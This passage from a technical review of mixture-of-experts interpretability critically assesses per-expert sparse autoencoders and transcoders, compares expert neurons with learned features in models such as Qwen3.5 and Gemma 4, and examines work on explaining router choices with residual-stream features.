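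This score treats the eight outputs separately, but the model uses their sum. If two weighted errors have lengths 3 and 4, the error in the sum has length 7 when they point in the same direction and length 1 when they point in opposite directions. This score therefore can't be converted into a score for the layer. It also can't be compared with the scores of Zhuo and colleagues' SAEs, which reconstructed the summed output with a much larger dictionary.

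### Three controls

Even if it doesn't matter which expert ran, a divided dictionary could score well because it stores more features, has fewer to choose between, or benefits from any division into banks. Bistras and Johnson therefore trained three other layouts with the same loss and the same limit of 32 active features. Each run used ten million tokens of C4, a corpus of web text. The scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds, measured on 250,000 other C4 tokens.

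| Layout | What determines the bank | Banks × features | Features to choose from, per token | Explained variance, SAE | Explained variance, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-expert banks | Which expert it is | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank banks | The expert's rank on that token | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow rank banks | The expert's rank on that token | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
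| Randomised identity | A random assignment of experts to banks | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

In the rank layouts, the first bank handles whichever expert the router scored highest on that token, the second bank handles the second-highest, and so on. The wide version has as many stored features and parameters as the per-expert banks, so if the per-expert banks outperform it, the reason can't be that they store more. The narrow version has as many features to choose from on each token as the per-expert banks. The randomised layout is the same as the per-expert design except that it reassigns experts to banks for every sequence of text, so no bank can adapt to one expert.

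The per-expert banks beat all three controls for both the SAE and the transcoder. The closest control for the SAE, the wide rank layout, scored 0.038 lower, and the closest for the transcoder, the narrow rank layout, scored 0.060 lower. These gaps are much larger than the chance differences between runs. Bistras and Johnson measured at two, five and ten million tokens, and each time the worst per-expert run scored higher than the best run of any control.

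The randomised transcoder's score of 0.118 is less dramatic than it looks because that control has an almost impossible task. Its input $x$ is the same for all eight open banks. A rank bank can in principle compute from $x$ which expert it has to imitate, because the router's ranking is a function of $x$. A randomised bank can compute which eight experts ran but not which of them is its own, so it can do little better than predict their average output. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge this and interpret the margin as the benefit of being able to identify the expert at all.

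The wide rank layout is the most important control, but one of its two weaknesses is that ranking divides up the experts poorly. The same expert may rank first on one token and sixth on the next, so several banks need their own copies of its features. If a wide bank divided its features evenly among the experts, each expert would get 64, compared with 512 in a bank of its own. A single dictionary of 65,536 features, all available for every expert's output, would avoid this duplication and be a stronger control, but Bistras and Johnson did not train one.

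The other weakness is that the wide banks were not fully trained. A wide bank can match a narrow one by leaving its extra features unused, so with enough training it should score at least as high, but in the transcoder it scores lower. The gap shrank from 0.041 at two million tokens to 0.029 at five million and about 0.025 at ten million, which suggests that the wide banks were catching up. Over the whole run, a feature is active about 4,900 times on average in the wide layout and about 78,000 times in the narrow one.

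The per-expert features also had only about 4,900 activations each, yet they did well. This is good evidence that knowing the expert speeds up learning early in training, but much weaker evidence about which layout would be ahead after a billion tokens.

### A quarter of the space

Part of the advantage comes from the shape of an expert. With $h_j$ for the value of hidden unit $j$ and $w_j$ for the matching column of the expert's last weight matrix, the output of a routed expert in Gemma 4 is

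$$E_i(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{704} h_j\, w_j$$

Only the $h_j$ change from token to token. Each of an expert's outputs is a weighted sum of the same 704 columns, so they all lie in a space of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the 2,816 available. Similarly, an expert with two hidden units in a three-dimensional space could only write to one plane. A bank reserved for that expert needs features for only that plane, instead of the many planes that a bank shared by many experts has to cover.

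The benefit depends on how the experts' spaces are oriented relative to each other. On average, a random direction has a quarter of its squared length inside any given expert's space. So if the spaces were oriented independently, a feature fitted to one expert would be of little use for another. An expert's outputs may also be concentrated in fewer directions than the maximum of 704. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* examined the last weight matrix of every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The strongest 256 of a matrix's 768 output directions account for about 65% of its total squared size, compared with 33% if all directions were equally strong. If Gemma 4's experts are similar, knowing which expert produced an output narrows down the output further.

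Bistras and Johnson acknowledge this confound and say that they have not measured it. Their experiment can't establish the meaningful division of labour suggested by their conclusion that the model "has already carved its computation at useful joints". If the layer were filled with 128 untrained networks of the same shape and tokens were sent to them arbitrarily, each network would still write into its own 704-dimensional space, and per-expert banks would probably still beat banks that mix the networks. Running the four layouts on such a randomised layer would show how much of the 0.038 comes from shape alone. Another way to find out is to fill each bank with 512 fixed random directions from its expert's space and train only the encoder.

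Work on routers gives better evidence for a division of labour. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) starts from the gradients of the prediction loss. When the router sends a token with input $x$ to expert $i$, training changes the router vector $w_i$ and each row of the expert's input weights, each by some multiple of $x$. An unselected expert gets no such change from that token. A router vector and its expert's input weights therefore build up from the same tokens, and should come to respond to similar inputs.

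Ahrac and colleagues found this pattern in three fully trained models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. The higher a selected expert's router score, the more strongly its input weights responded to the token. In OLMoE, another open MoE model, they also removed the component of each selected expert's input that lies along its router vector, while keeping the selected experts and gate weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical direction taken from the same expert's weights. So the router selects an expert based on information that the expert then uses, which makes it plausible that per-expert transcoders would find features specific to each expert. But they trained no dictionaries and did not test Gemma 4.

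A dictionary might find an equally good way to divide expert outputs without the router's choice, even if that choice is informative. Bistras and Johnson suggest training a new router to assign the outputs to the same 128 banks. If it did as well as Gemma 4's own router, the only advantage of using Gemma 4's choices would be that the dictionary had less to learn.

### The missing comparisons

None of the four layouts is a dictionary on the summed output, so the experiment doesn't show whether per-expert dictionaries are better than one for the whole layer. A fair test would weight and add the eight reconstructions, train an SAE on the layer's summed output with 32 active features in total, and compare both results with the true sum. Per-expert dictionaries could reconstruct the sum less accurately even if each describes its own expert well, because they can use at most four features for each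 selected expert, whereas a layer-wide SAE can use all 32 for whatever matters most in the sum.

The simplest baseline is also missing. An expert's hidden units already form a kind of dictionary, with the columns $w_j$ as its directions. For each selected expert, one could keep the four terms $h_j w_j$ with the largest norm, which requires no training. The comparison would not be exact, because an expert has 704 hidden units while a bank has only 512 features, and because this method has to run the expert that a transcoder is supposed to replace. It would still show whether the learned features improve on the expert's own hidden units.

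Bistras and Johnson also did not examine what any feature responds to. A bank could reconstruct its expert better than the controls do and still have features that nobody can interpret. Nor did they put the reconstructions back into the model to measure how much worse its predictions become, which is the standard test for transcoders on dense models. The transcoder's score of 0.432 suggests the predictions would become considerably worse. In an attribution graph, more than half of the variance would be unexplained and would go into error nodes.

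These results come from one layer and very short training. The ten million training tokens amount to 611 steps, and because only eight of 128 experts are active for each token, each bank trains on an average of 625,000 expert outputs. Zhuo and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 320 times as many tokens. Bistras and Johnson describe their result as a measure of early learning and note that the wide rank banks might improve with longer training or their own settings.

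Two details of the procedure could favour the per-expert banks. The team had consulted the evaluation text while developing the rule for selecting features. The six per-expert runs came from an earlier experiment, so the team knew their scores before it planned and trained the 18 control runs. The margins are large compared with the variation between seeds, but a repeat with new runs and new text would be more convincing.

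The design also took more chip time to train than the wide rank layout, 10–12% more for the SAE and 10–16% more for the transcoder, even though it scores only a sixteenth as many features on each token. Bistras and Johnson suspect that the overhead of sending tokens to many small banks is one cause, but they did not finish profiling the running time.

### Will the banks learn the same features twice?

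Dividing a dictionary into banks risks duplication, since two banks may learn the same feature. The evidence on this comes from a different kind of system with a confusingly similar name, an SAE that is itself built out of experts. Researchers divide its dictionary into banks and train a new router to choose between them, usually to save computing time. The resulting SAE can work on any model. The SAE of Zhuo and colleagues, by contrast, is a single undivided dictionary applied to a model with experts. NR-SAE has banks but no router of its own, because it uses the routing choices of the model it describes.

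Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE of the first kind for GPT-2, a dense model. They trained the router together with the dictionary. It sends each activation to a single bank, which reconstructs the activation alone, and the router's probability for that bank scales the result. The usual test for duplicates, described in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), computes the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors of every pair of features. With a threshold of 0.9, Mudide and colleagues found that 5–10% of the features in Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate, compared with none in ordinary SAEs. With the same total number of features, the Switch SAEs also gave worse reconstructions, especially of feed-forward outputs.

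Opening only one bank at a time leads to copies of features, and concepts that occur more widely need copies in more banks. Plural nouns, for example, occur in both recipes and court rulings. If the router sends recipes to one bank and rulings to another, both banks need a feature for plural nouns, because neither can use the other's.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, reduced the duplication with two changes. Their SAE, also trained on GPT-2, has 24,576 features. It opens several banks for each activation (for example, 8 of 256 or 2 of 64) and keeps the largest features across all the open banks. One bank can then supply the plural noun feature while another supplies the cooking feature. At the same threshold of 0.9, versions with two or more open banks had far fewer duplicates than versions with one.

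The second change pushes the features within a bank apart. With $\bar w$ for the average of a bank's encoder vectors, each encoder vector $w$ becomes

$$w' = \bar w + (1 + \omega)(w - \bar w)$$

where $\omega$ is a number learned in training. A positive $\omega$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes a feature from the rest of its bank, and in these experiments $\omega$ always settled on a positive value. With 16 active features, this change alone more than halved the share of features with a near-duplicate. Xu and colleagues put the total reduction at 99% compared with earlier SAEs of this kind. Some duplication survived, though. When they looked at the features active on the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, two features in the same bank both stood for Apple the company.

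Nobody has counted the duplicate features in NR-SAE, and the count for Switch SAEs could be too high or too low as an estimate. In GPT-2, every bank describes the same layer's activations, so a duplicate is an artifact of dividing the dictionary. Each bank in Gemma 4 describes a different network, so if two experts both write "plural noun" into the residual stream, it is correct for both banks to have that feature. The shared expert might make such cases rarer if it holds common knowledge, as its designers intend.

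However, the main remedy of Xu and colleagues doesn't carry over to NR-SAE. NR-SAE uses eight banks at once, but each has to rebuild its own expert's output from its own four features, so a plural-noun feature in one bank can't replace one in another.

How common duplicates are therefore depends on how much the experts overlap. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compares the inputs that different experts receive, at three layers in each of six MoE models. The separation between experts was typically about as large as the variation within a single expert's inputs (median ratio 0.969), so the inputs of different experts are far from distinct. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) averages each expert's output over a sample of text and calculates the effective number of dimensions these averages span. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this number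 never exceeded about 65% of the number of experts.

This suggests overlap but doesn't measure duplicated features. An average over many tokens hides the individual concepts an expert writes. The effective dimension also falls if some average vectors are much longer than others, even when none overlap. Zhuo and colleagues found that most features in Qwen3 have a single dominant expert, which appears to be evidence against overlap. But if their dictionary split shared concepts by expert, the resulting features would be duplicates.

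A count in Gemma 4 would be unusually informative because of the limited output space of each expert. For two randomly oriented spaces that each fill a fraction $\alpha$ of a large number of dimensions, the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is about

$$\sqrt{4\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 1/4$, that is 0.87. If the decoder vectors have come to lie in their experts' spaces, a similarity above 0.9 between two vectors from different banks would be hard to explain by chance. It would mean the two experts can write in nearly the same direction. The next step would be to check whether both features respond to the same contexts. If they do, switching off one feature would not remove the concept from the layer, because the other expert could still write it.

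## Learned features against the experts' own neurons: Qwen3.5

Training a dictionary is worthwhile only if it describes a layer better than the expert neurons, which come with the model. Most researchers stopped analyzing dense models by single neurons because each neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An MoE layer has far more neurons than a dense layer and uses only a small share of them on each token, so each neuron might not have to represent as many concepts.

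### An MoE layer as one wide, sparse layer

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, rewrite an MoE layer as a single feed-forward layer with a very wide hidden layer that is mostly zero. Suppose each expert has $H$ neurons. Write $h^{(i)}_j(x)$ for the value of neuron $j$ in expert $i$, and $w^{(i)}_j$ for the direction it writes. With each expert's output written out neuron by neuron, the routed sum becomes

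$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x) \sum_{j=1}^{H} h^{(i)}_j(x)\, w^{(i)}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{H} \big(g_i(x)\, h^{(i)}_j(x)\big)\, w^{(i)}_j$$

The second step moves the gate weight inside and extends the sum to all $N$ experts, which changes nothing if unselected experts have a gate weight of zero. If the $NH$ bracketed numbers form a vector $z$ and the directions form the columns of a matrix $W$, the layer is $y = Wz$. A neuron with value 2 in an expert with gate weight 0.3 has the entry 0.6 in $z$. If the router doesn't select the expert, the entry is 0.

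The decoder of a transcoder has the same form, so each expert neuron is a ready-made feature whose activation is the neuron's value times its expert's gate weight. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts with 512 neurons each and a shared expert with another 512, or 131,584 neurons per layer. The router selects eight experts per token, so at most 4,608 neurons (3.5%), including those in the shared expert, contribute on any token.

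That is sparse for a network, but it is still a lot to use in an explanation, since the dictionaries in the previous experiments used 32 or 100 features per token. Yang and colleagues also warn that the neurons of a selected expert are mostly active together, so one neuron can still represent several concepts. They add that training shapes the router for performance rather than readability.

### A transcoder that partly copies the neurons

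In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how much a transcoder captures beyond the experts' own neurons. They trained transcoders with 32 active features on layer 26 of the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and compared the features with the neurons one by one.

To do that, they needed an encoder vector for each neuron. A neuron in this model multiplies two readings of its input:

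$$h = \sigma(p \cdot x)\,(q \cdot x)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are learned vectors, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that is near zero for large negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. (Engineers call this a gated network, but it has nothing to do with the router's gate weight.) When $p \cdot x$ is large and positive,

$$h \approx (p \cdot x)(q \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\big((p+q)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((p-q)\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

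So the neuron's activation is strongly positive when the input points along $p+q$ and strongly negative when it points along $p-q$. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the neuron as two features, one for each sign, which write in opposite directions.

They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with either of a neuron's two input directions and its decoder vector has a similarity above 0.7 with that neuron's output direction. Such a match can't be due to chance, because two random directions in Qwen3.5's 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But the criterion is fairly loose, because at a similarity of 0.7 only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

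Counting both signs, the layer has 263,168 neuron directions. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, so it could copy almost all of them. If it did, there would be little point in training it. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried both the usual random initialisation and one that set each encoder vector to a randomly chosen neuron direction plus some noise.

| | Random start | Start from neuron directions |
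|---|---|---|
| Features that match a neuron | 15.8% | 30.7% |
| Neurons matched by at least one feature | 25.6% | 44.0% |

Neither transcoder comes close to copying all the neurons. Even when training started from the neurons' own directions, most neurons ended up without a match. Matched neurons tend to fire more often than unmatched ones. If we pick one of each at random, the matched neuron fires more often in 79% of cases when training began from a random start, and in 63% when it began from the neuron directions.

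The copying is poor partly because training rewards the right output, and many different sets of directions give nearly the same output. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this with a layer of Gemma 3 4B, a dense model. They trained a second layer of the same shape to reproduce its outputs, and only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in the new one. With half the neurons, the figure fell to 28.2%, and with an eighth, to 0.9%. Yet even the smallest layer left only 15.2% of the variance unexplained. For example, no neuron in the trained layer closely resembled an original neuron that fires on the opening bracket of an aside, but several neurons for other punctuation, especially one for dashes, together pushed the output in the same direction when the original fired.

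Routing should make it even harder for a transcoder feature to copy an expert neuron. The feature responds to a direction in the input, but the neuron contributes only if the router selected its expert, so even a feature with exactly the right directions could fire on tokens where the expert didn't run. Ahrac and colleagues found that routers favour experts whose weights respond strongly to the token, which suggests that this happens less often than it otherwise might. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report how often it happens.

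### Are the other features worth having?

Most features in the Qwen3.5 transcoders match no neuron. They could be real concepts that the model spreads over several neurons, or they could be artifacts of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski favour the second explanation for many such features, based on tests in dense models.

They first compared how small changes in the input affect the output of the transcoder and of the real layer. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices of first derivatives had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05. Attribution graphs depend on these local effects, so such a low similarity is a serious problem for the features that match no neuron.

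Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random start, reasoning that a real feature should turn up in both. About 20,400 of one transcoder's roughly 260,000 features recurred in the other, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. But this result depends heavily on the training method. With a different activation function (JumpReLU) and different training code, 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 features matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the large group of stable features that match no neuron, so it is too early to dismiss them.

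They advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which they say rules out transcoders for MoE models in practice. On Qwen3.5, four per neuron would be about 526,000 features per layer. Training one would take a lot of compute but seems feasible, since Zhuo and colleagues trained SAEs with a million features on Qwen3-30B-A3B, more than ten for each of a layer's 98,304 neurons. A transcoder of that relative width on Qwen3.5 would show whether the copying improves and what the remaining features add.

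### Can one neuron stand for a phrase?

Common two-word phrases such as "social security" and "public health" are a good test of fine detail because there are many of them and each is rare. For each of 1,500 such phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected text containing the phrase and text containing only one of its words. They picked the neuron or feature in the first six layers that best separated the two kinds of text, then found the passage of web text that activated it most. If the neuron or feature stands for the phrase, that passage should contain the phrase.

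| Units | Phrases found in the top passage |
|---|---|
| Neurons of Gemma 3 4B (dense) | 0.0% |
| Neurons of Qwen3 4B (dense) | 0.6% |
| Routed-expert neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 20.1% |
| Transcoder features, Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% |
| Transcoder features, Qwen3 4B, nested training | 21.7% |
| Transcoder features, Qwen3 4B, ordinary training | 2.6% |

The 75.6% comes from Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries from Google DeepMind. "Nested training" means that the first part of the dictionary also has to work on its own.

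Gemma 4's routed neurons match far more phrases than any dense model's neurons here, and more than one of the transcoders, perhaps partly because each layer has 90,112 of them, compared with 10,240 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. A second set of neurons from Gemma 4, presumably those of the shared expert, matches only 0.9% of phrases, about as few as in a dense model, so the gain doesn't come simply from Gemma 4 being newer and larger. A good transcoder still matches several times as many phrases as the routed neurons.

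The test also shows that a good classification score can be misleading, because a neuron can separate a phrase from near misses and still respond more strongly to something else. On average, the best single neuron in each early layer of the dense Qwen3 4B ranked a true example above a false one about 95% of the time. Gemma 4's routed neurons did slightly worse, at 87–96% depending on the layer. But the dense neurons were almost never most active on the phrase they had been chosen for.

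### Probing the experts for single-neuron concepts

The best-known evidence that expert neurons are readable comes from *The Expert Strikes Back*. In it, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six MoE models with six dense ones using k-sparse probing, where k is the number of neurons, not experts. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX subscripts, function calls in code, and words that begin with a capital. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and found the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two halves. They then trained a simple classifier on 1 to 64 of those neurons. If one neuron is enough, the network may have a neuron dedicated to the concept, whereas needing dozens means the concept is spread across many neurons.

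They repeated this for every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, and reported the best F1 score for each concept. F1 combines the share of examples found with the share of positive answers that were right, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The MoE models scored higher throughout. The gap was widest with a single neuron, and experts often scored nearly as well with one neuron as they did with any number of neurons.

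Two comparisons suggest that routing is the cause. OLMoE-1B-7B, with about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, beat the dense OLMo-7B, so the total number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. The models that run a smaller share of their experts also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8. But this is a correlation across a handful of models that differ in many other ways, including the number and size of their experts.

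The design also favours the MoE models in two ways. First, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts with 4.7 million neurons, whereas the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with about 350,000. The best of 6,144 scores will be higher than the best of 36 even if the typical neuron is no better. Second, the scores are noisy because each expert's classifier uses only the tokens routed to that expert. If routing were even, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would get about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving fewer than 80 for testing. Choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the part of the advantage that comes from noise.

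The other problem is that filtering by expert can unbalance the numbers of examples and non-examples. If 95% of the tokens that reach a LaTeX expert are LaTeX, a classifier that labels every token as LaTeX has an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, repeated the method with balanced accuracy, which avoids this second problem. It averages the scores on examples and non-examples, so always answering "yes" gives only 50%. They used 20 concepts from users' stated preferences, such as formal or casual style, with about 50,000 tokens per class. OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral again did better than dense models with similar active parameters, even with one neuron. This makes the difference more credible, although they too chose the best expert by its test score.

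It is still unclear how well such scores measure what a neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran single-unit probes on 113 classification tasks in eight dense models, and ordinary neurons matched or beat transcoder features in all eight. In Gemma 2 2B, neurons scored 0.851 and transcoder features 0.780. If this test measured how cleanly a unit represents one concept, neurons in dense models would do so at least as cleanly as the features meant to replace them.

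### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues conclude that each expert can be explained as a whole, without analyzing its neurons or learned features. For every expert in selected layers of three MoE models, they gave a language model 20 passages in which the expert's weighted output was largest, along with the tokens that output most promotes. The language model wrote a one-sentence label, and another model used the label to tell the expert's passages from those of other experts. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B were often above 0.9. One expert in OLMoE's last layer, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX formulas.

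The passages all come from the top of each expert's range, so a high score doesn't mean the label fits everything the expert does. One label, which scored only 0.18, described an expert as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming", but the expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

To test whether the labels describe real effects, the team chose 30 experts from three layers of OLMoE and had a language model write 20 test sentences for each, based only on its label. Each sentence has a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The team ranked all the experts in the layer by how much their outputs directly raised the target's logit. In most cases the labelled expert came first or at least in the top eight. When the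 sentence was written for a different expert, the router left the labelled expert unselected in 80% of cases.

The top-eight result is weaker evidence than it seems, because OLMoE runs exactly eight of its 64 experts on each token. The other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is automatically in the top eight. The 80% isn't surprising either, since a random expert would be unselected 87.5% of the time. The test does show that the labels predict quite well when the router will select an expert. The first-place rankings are better evidence that the expert promotes the intended word. The test doesn't show what the model would do without a given expert, because Herbst and colleagues didn't remove or change any experts, although they call it a causal test.

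Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, give a reason to look inside the expert after all. They measure the importance of each routed neuron for a body of text by the size of its term in the wide-layer identity:

$$I^{(i)}_j = \big\lVert w^{(i)}_j \big\rVert \sqrt{\sum_x \big(g_i(x)\, h^{(i)}_j(x)\big)^2}$$

They computed this for six MoE models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on text such as mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. In each layer they took the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds.

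Part of this overlap arises because the router sends similar text to the same experts. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues compared it with a baseline that kept the number of top neurons in each expert but picked the neurons at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than the baseline. This suggests that different kinds of text rely on particular neurons within an expert, which a label for the whole expert doesn't identify. The kinds of text are very broad, though, so a neuron that matters for medicine could still respond to many unrelated medical words.

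### What learned features still add

Learned features have the clearest advantage over neurons below peak activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages for each of two neurons or two features and asked which one a further passage belonged to. When all the passages came from the top of the activation range, the neurons of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features. When the passages came from the whole range, the neurons did noticeably worse. But learned features also become harder to explain at lower activations. Islam and colleagues trained a crosscoder on their MoE models, and their explanations of its features had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.88 for the strongest activations but only 0.63 to 0.70 overall.

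A dictionary can also combine neurons into a feature more specific than any one of them. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "Ted". A transcoder feature fires only on "red", and a weighted sum of four neurons reproduces its decoder vector with a cosine similarity of 0.85. In an MoE model, such neurons could belong to different experts, in which case a layer-wide dictionary could combine them but a per-expert one couldn't.

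Transcoders also reconstruct a layer more accurately than an equally small number of neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons on their own gave a worse reconstruction than a constant would. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear map to correct the neurons' summed output, the neurons disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, even though their reconstruction error was still higher.

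All these comparisons used dense models. A similar test on Qwen3.5 would require keeping the 32 largest gate-weighted neurons on each token and comparing them with the transcoder's 32 features on reconstruction, predictions, and readability across the whole activation range. Routed neurons did well on the phrase test, so I expect the transcoder's advantage to be smaller in Qwen3.5 than in a dense model.

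### Models built to have readable units

Some researchers change the architecture to avoid needing a dictionary afterwards. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X keeps the MoE layout but addresses both of their reservations about it. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and its router favours experts estimated to have the fewest active neurons.

They first trained small models on records of chess games, because the position on the board gives a known set of concepts to look for. For each property of the board, the coverage score takes the F1 score of the neuron that best detects it, then averages these scores. A dense model scored 0.356, an ordinary MoE model 0.424 and MoE-X 0.428, so the MoE layout accounts for nearly all the improvement. On a second score, which measures how well the neurons recover the whole board, the dense model scored 0.608, the ordinary MoE model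 0.734 and MoE-X 0.840. The MoE layout accounts for slightly more than half of this improvement, and ReLU for most of the rest.

MoE-X performed about as well on ordinary text as standard MoE models of the same size. On one test, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, worse than its counterpart's 18.36, but the larger one did better than its counterpart, with 14.78 against 15.43. Language-model explanations of the smaller model's neurons were about as accurate as those of SAE features from GPT-2, and explanations of the larger model's neurons were more accurate. These models have only eight experts per layer, far fewer than Qwen3.5.

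Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, change the experts so that each of the 768 in a layer reads the whole input but writes to a different one of the 768 numbers in the layer's output. The router selects 38 experts per token.

To score readability, a language model describes each output number from passages where it is large and then rates how well the description fits new passages. If $r$ is that rating and $q$ is the rating for a description borrowed from another output number, both between 0 and 1, then

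$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

The new design scored 0.523, compared with 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for a standard MoE model. The standard model's low score doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, because Mankash and colleagues scored the numbers in the layer's output, to which every expert contributes, rather than the neurons inside the experts.

The new design predicted text considerably worse than the standard MoE model. Its loss was 2.417, compared with 2.22 for the standard model and 2.452 for the dense one, so its perplexity was about 22% higher than the standard model's. However, the standard model had a third more parameters and used 3% more computation per token. Training an SAE on the new model's outputs still helped, raising specificity from 0.523 to 0.556.

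## Using features to explain which experts are chosen: gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE

The router selects experts for each token by reading the residual stream, so a dictionary meant to explain its choices should be applied there too. Describing what an expert writes doesn't explain why the router selected it. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde) used residual-stream features to predict which experts a router selects, and then to describe each expert's selections in plain English. It studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 24 layers that runs 4 of 32 experts per token.

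### Dictionaries in the residual stream

For gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues used public SAEs for five layers, each with 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active per token depending on the version. For OLMoE, they trained their own SAEs on four layers, with 32,768 features and 32 active per token, which took about two hours on one GPU. The Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base are also residual-stream SAEs. None of these SAEs accounts for routing, since each applies the same encoder and decoder to every token. That matters less here than for explaining an expert's output, because the router also applies the same weights to every token.

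The SAEs in *RouterInterp* read the residual stream before the layer's attention block, whereas the router comes after it. Information that attention brings in from other tokens at that layer can therefore affect the router's choice, but the features can't capture it.

To find out how much information about routing the features contain, Lasy and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each expert to predict from a token's feature activations whether the router will select that expert. Macro-F1 is the average of the classifiers' F1 scores, with every expert counted equally.

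| Information given to the predictor | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest entries of the residual vector | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The token-based predictions come from counting which experts the router selects most often for each token or pair of tokens. Their low scores on gpt-oss-20b show that routing in that model depends heavily on context. The comparison with the residual vector is less convincing because, to match the SAE's sparsity, that classifier uses only 32 of the 2,048 numbers in OLMoE's vector, while 32 SAE features reconstruct about 94% of the vector's variance. A classifier on the full vector would show how much routing information the SAE loses.

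The score of 0.73 for gpt-oss-20b is for one layer only. With the same type of SAE, the scores at layers 4, 8, 16 and 20 are 0.57, 0.70, 0.44 and 0.79. Lasy and colleagues link the low score at layer 16 to its SAE, which misses 19% of the variance, more than at any other layer they used. This is plausible, because the largest entries of the residual vector give a better score there, 0.56. The same explanation doesn't work for layer 4, where the SAE misses less than 4% of the variance. Every method does poorly at that layer, which would make sense if the router relied heavily on the attention output, which is not an input to any of them.

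### Estimating a feature's effect on the selection

A good prediction doesn't show which features made the router select an expert. To estimate that, Lasy and colleagues start from how close the expert is to the cut-off. Let $\tau_i(x)$ be the k-th highest router score among all experts other than $i$. The router selects expert $i$ when its score exceeds this threshold, so the margin

$$m_i(x) = r_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

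is positive for selected experts and negative for the rest. Suppose a router selects two of four experts and their scores are 3.0, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.0. The expert with 2.5 has a margin of 0.4, because the second-highest score among the others is 2.1. The expert with 2.1 has a margin of −0.4, because its threshold is 2.5.

The contribution of feature $f$ to this margin is approximately

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

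where $z_f$ and $d_f$ are the feature's activation and decoder vector. This is the same linear shortcut as in attribution patching. If a feature contributes 0.6 to a margin of 0.4, removing it should leave a margin of about −0.2, and the router would drop the expert.

Because the margin changes smoothly, it has a useful gradient even though the selection itself changes abruptly. But the estimate assumes that the same expert keeps setting the threshold. If removing the feature also raised the fourth expert's score from 1.0 to 2.3, that expert would set the threshold for the expert with 2.5. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the estimate also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error.

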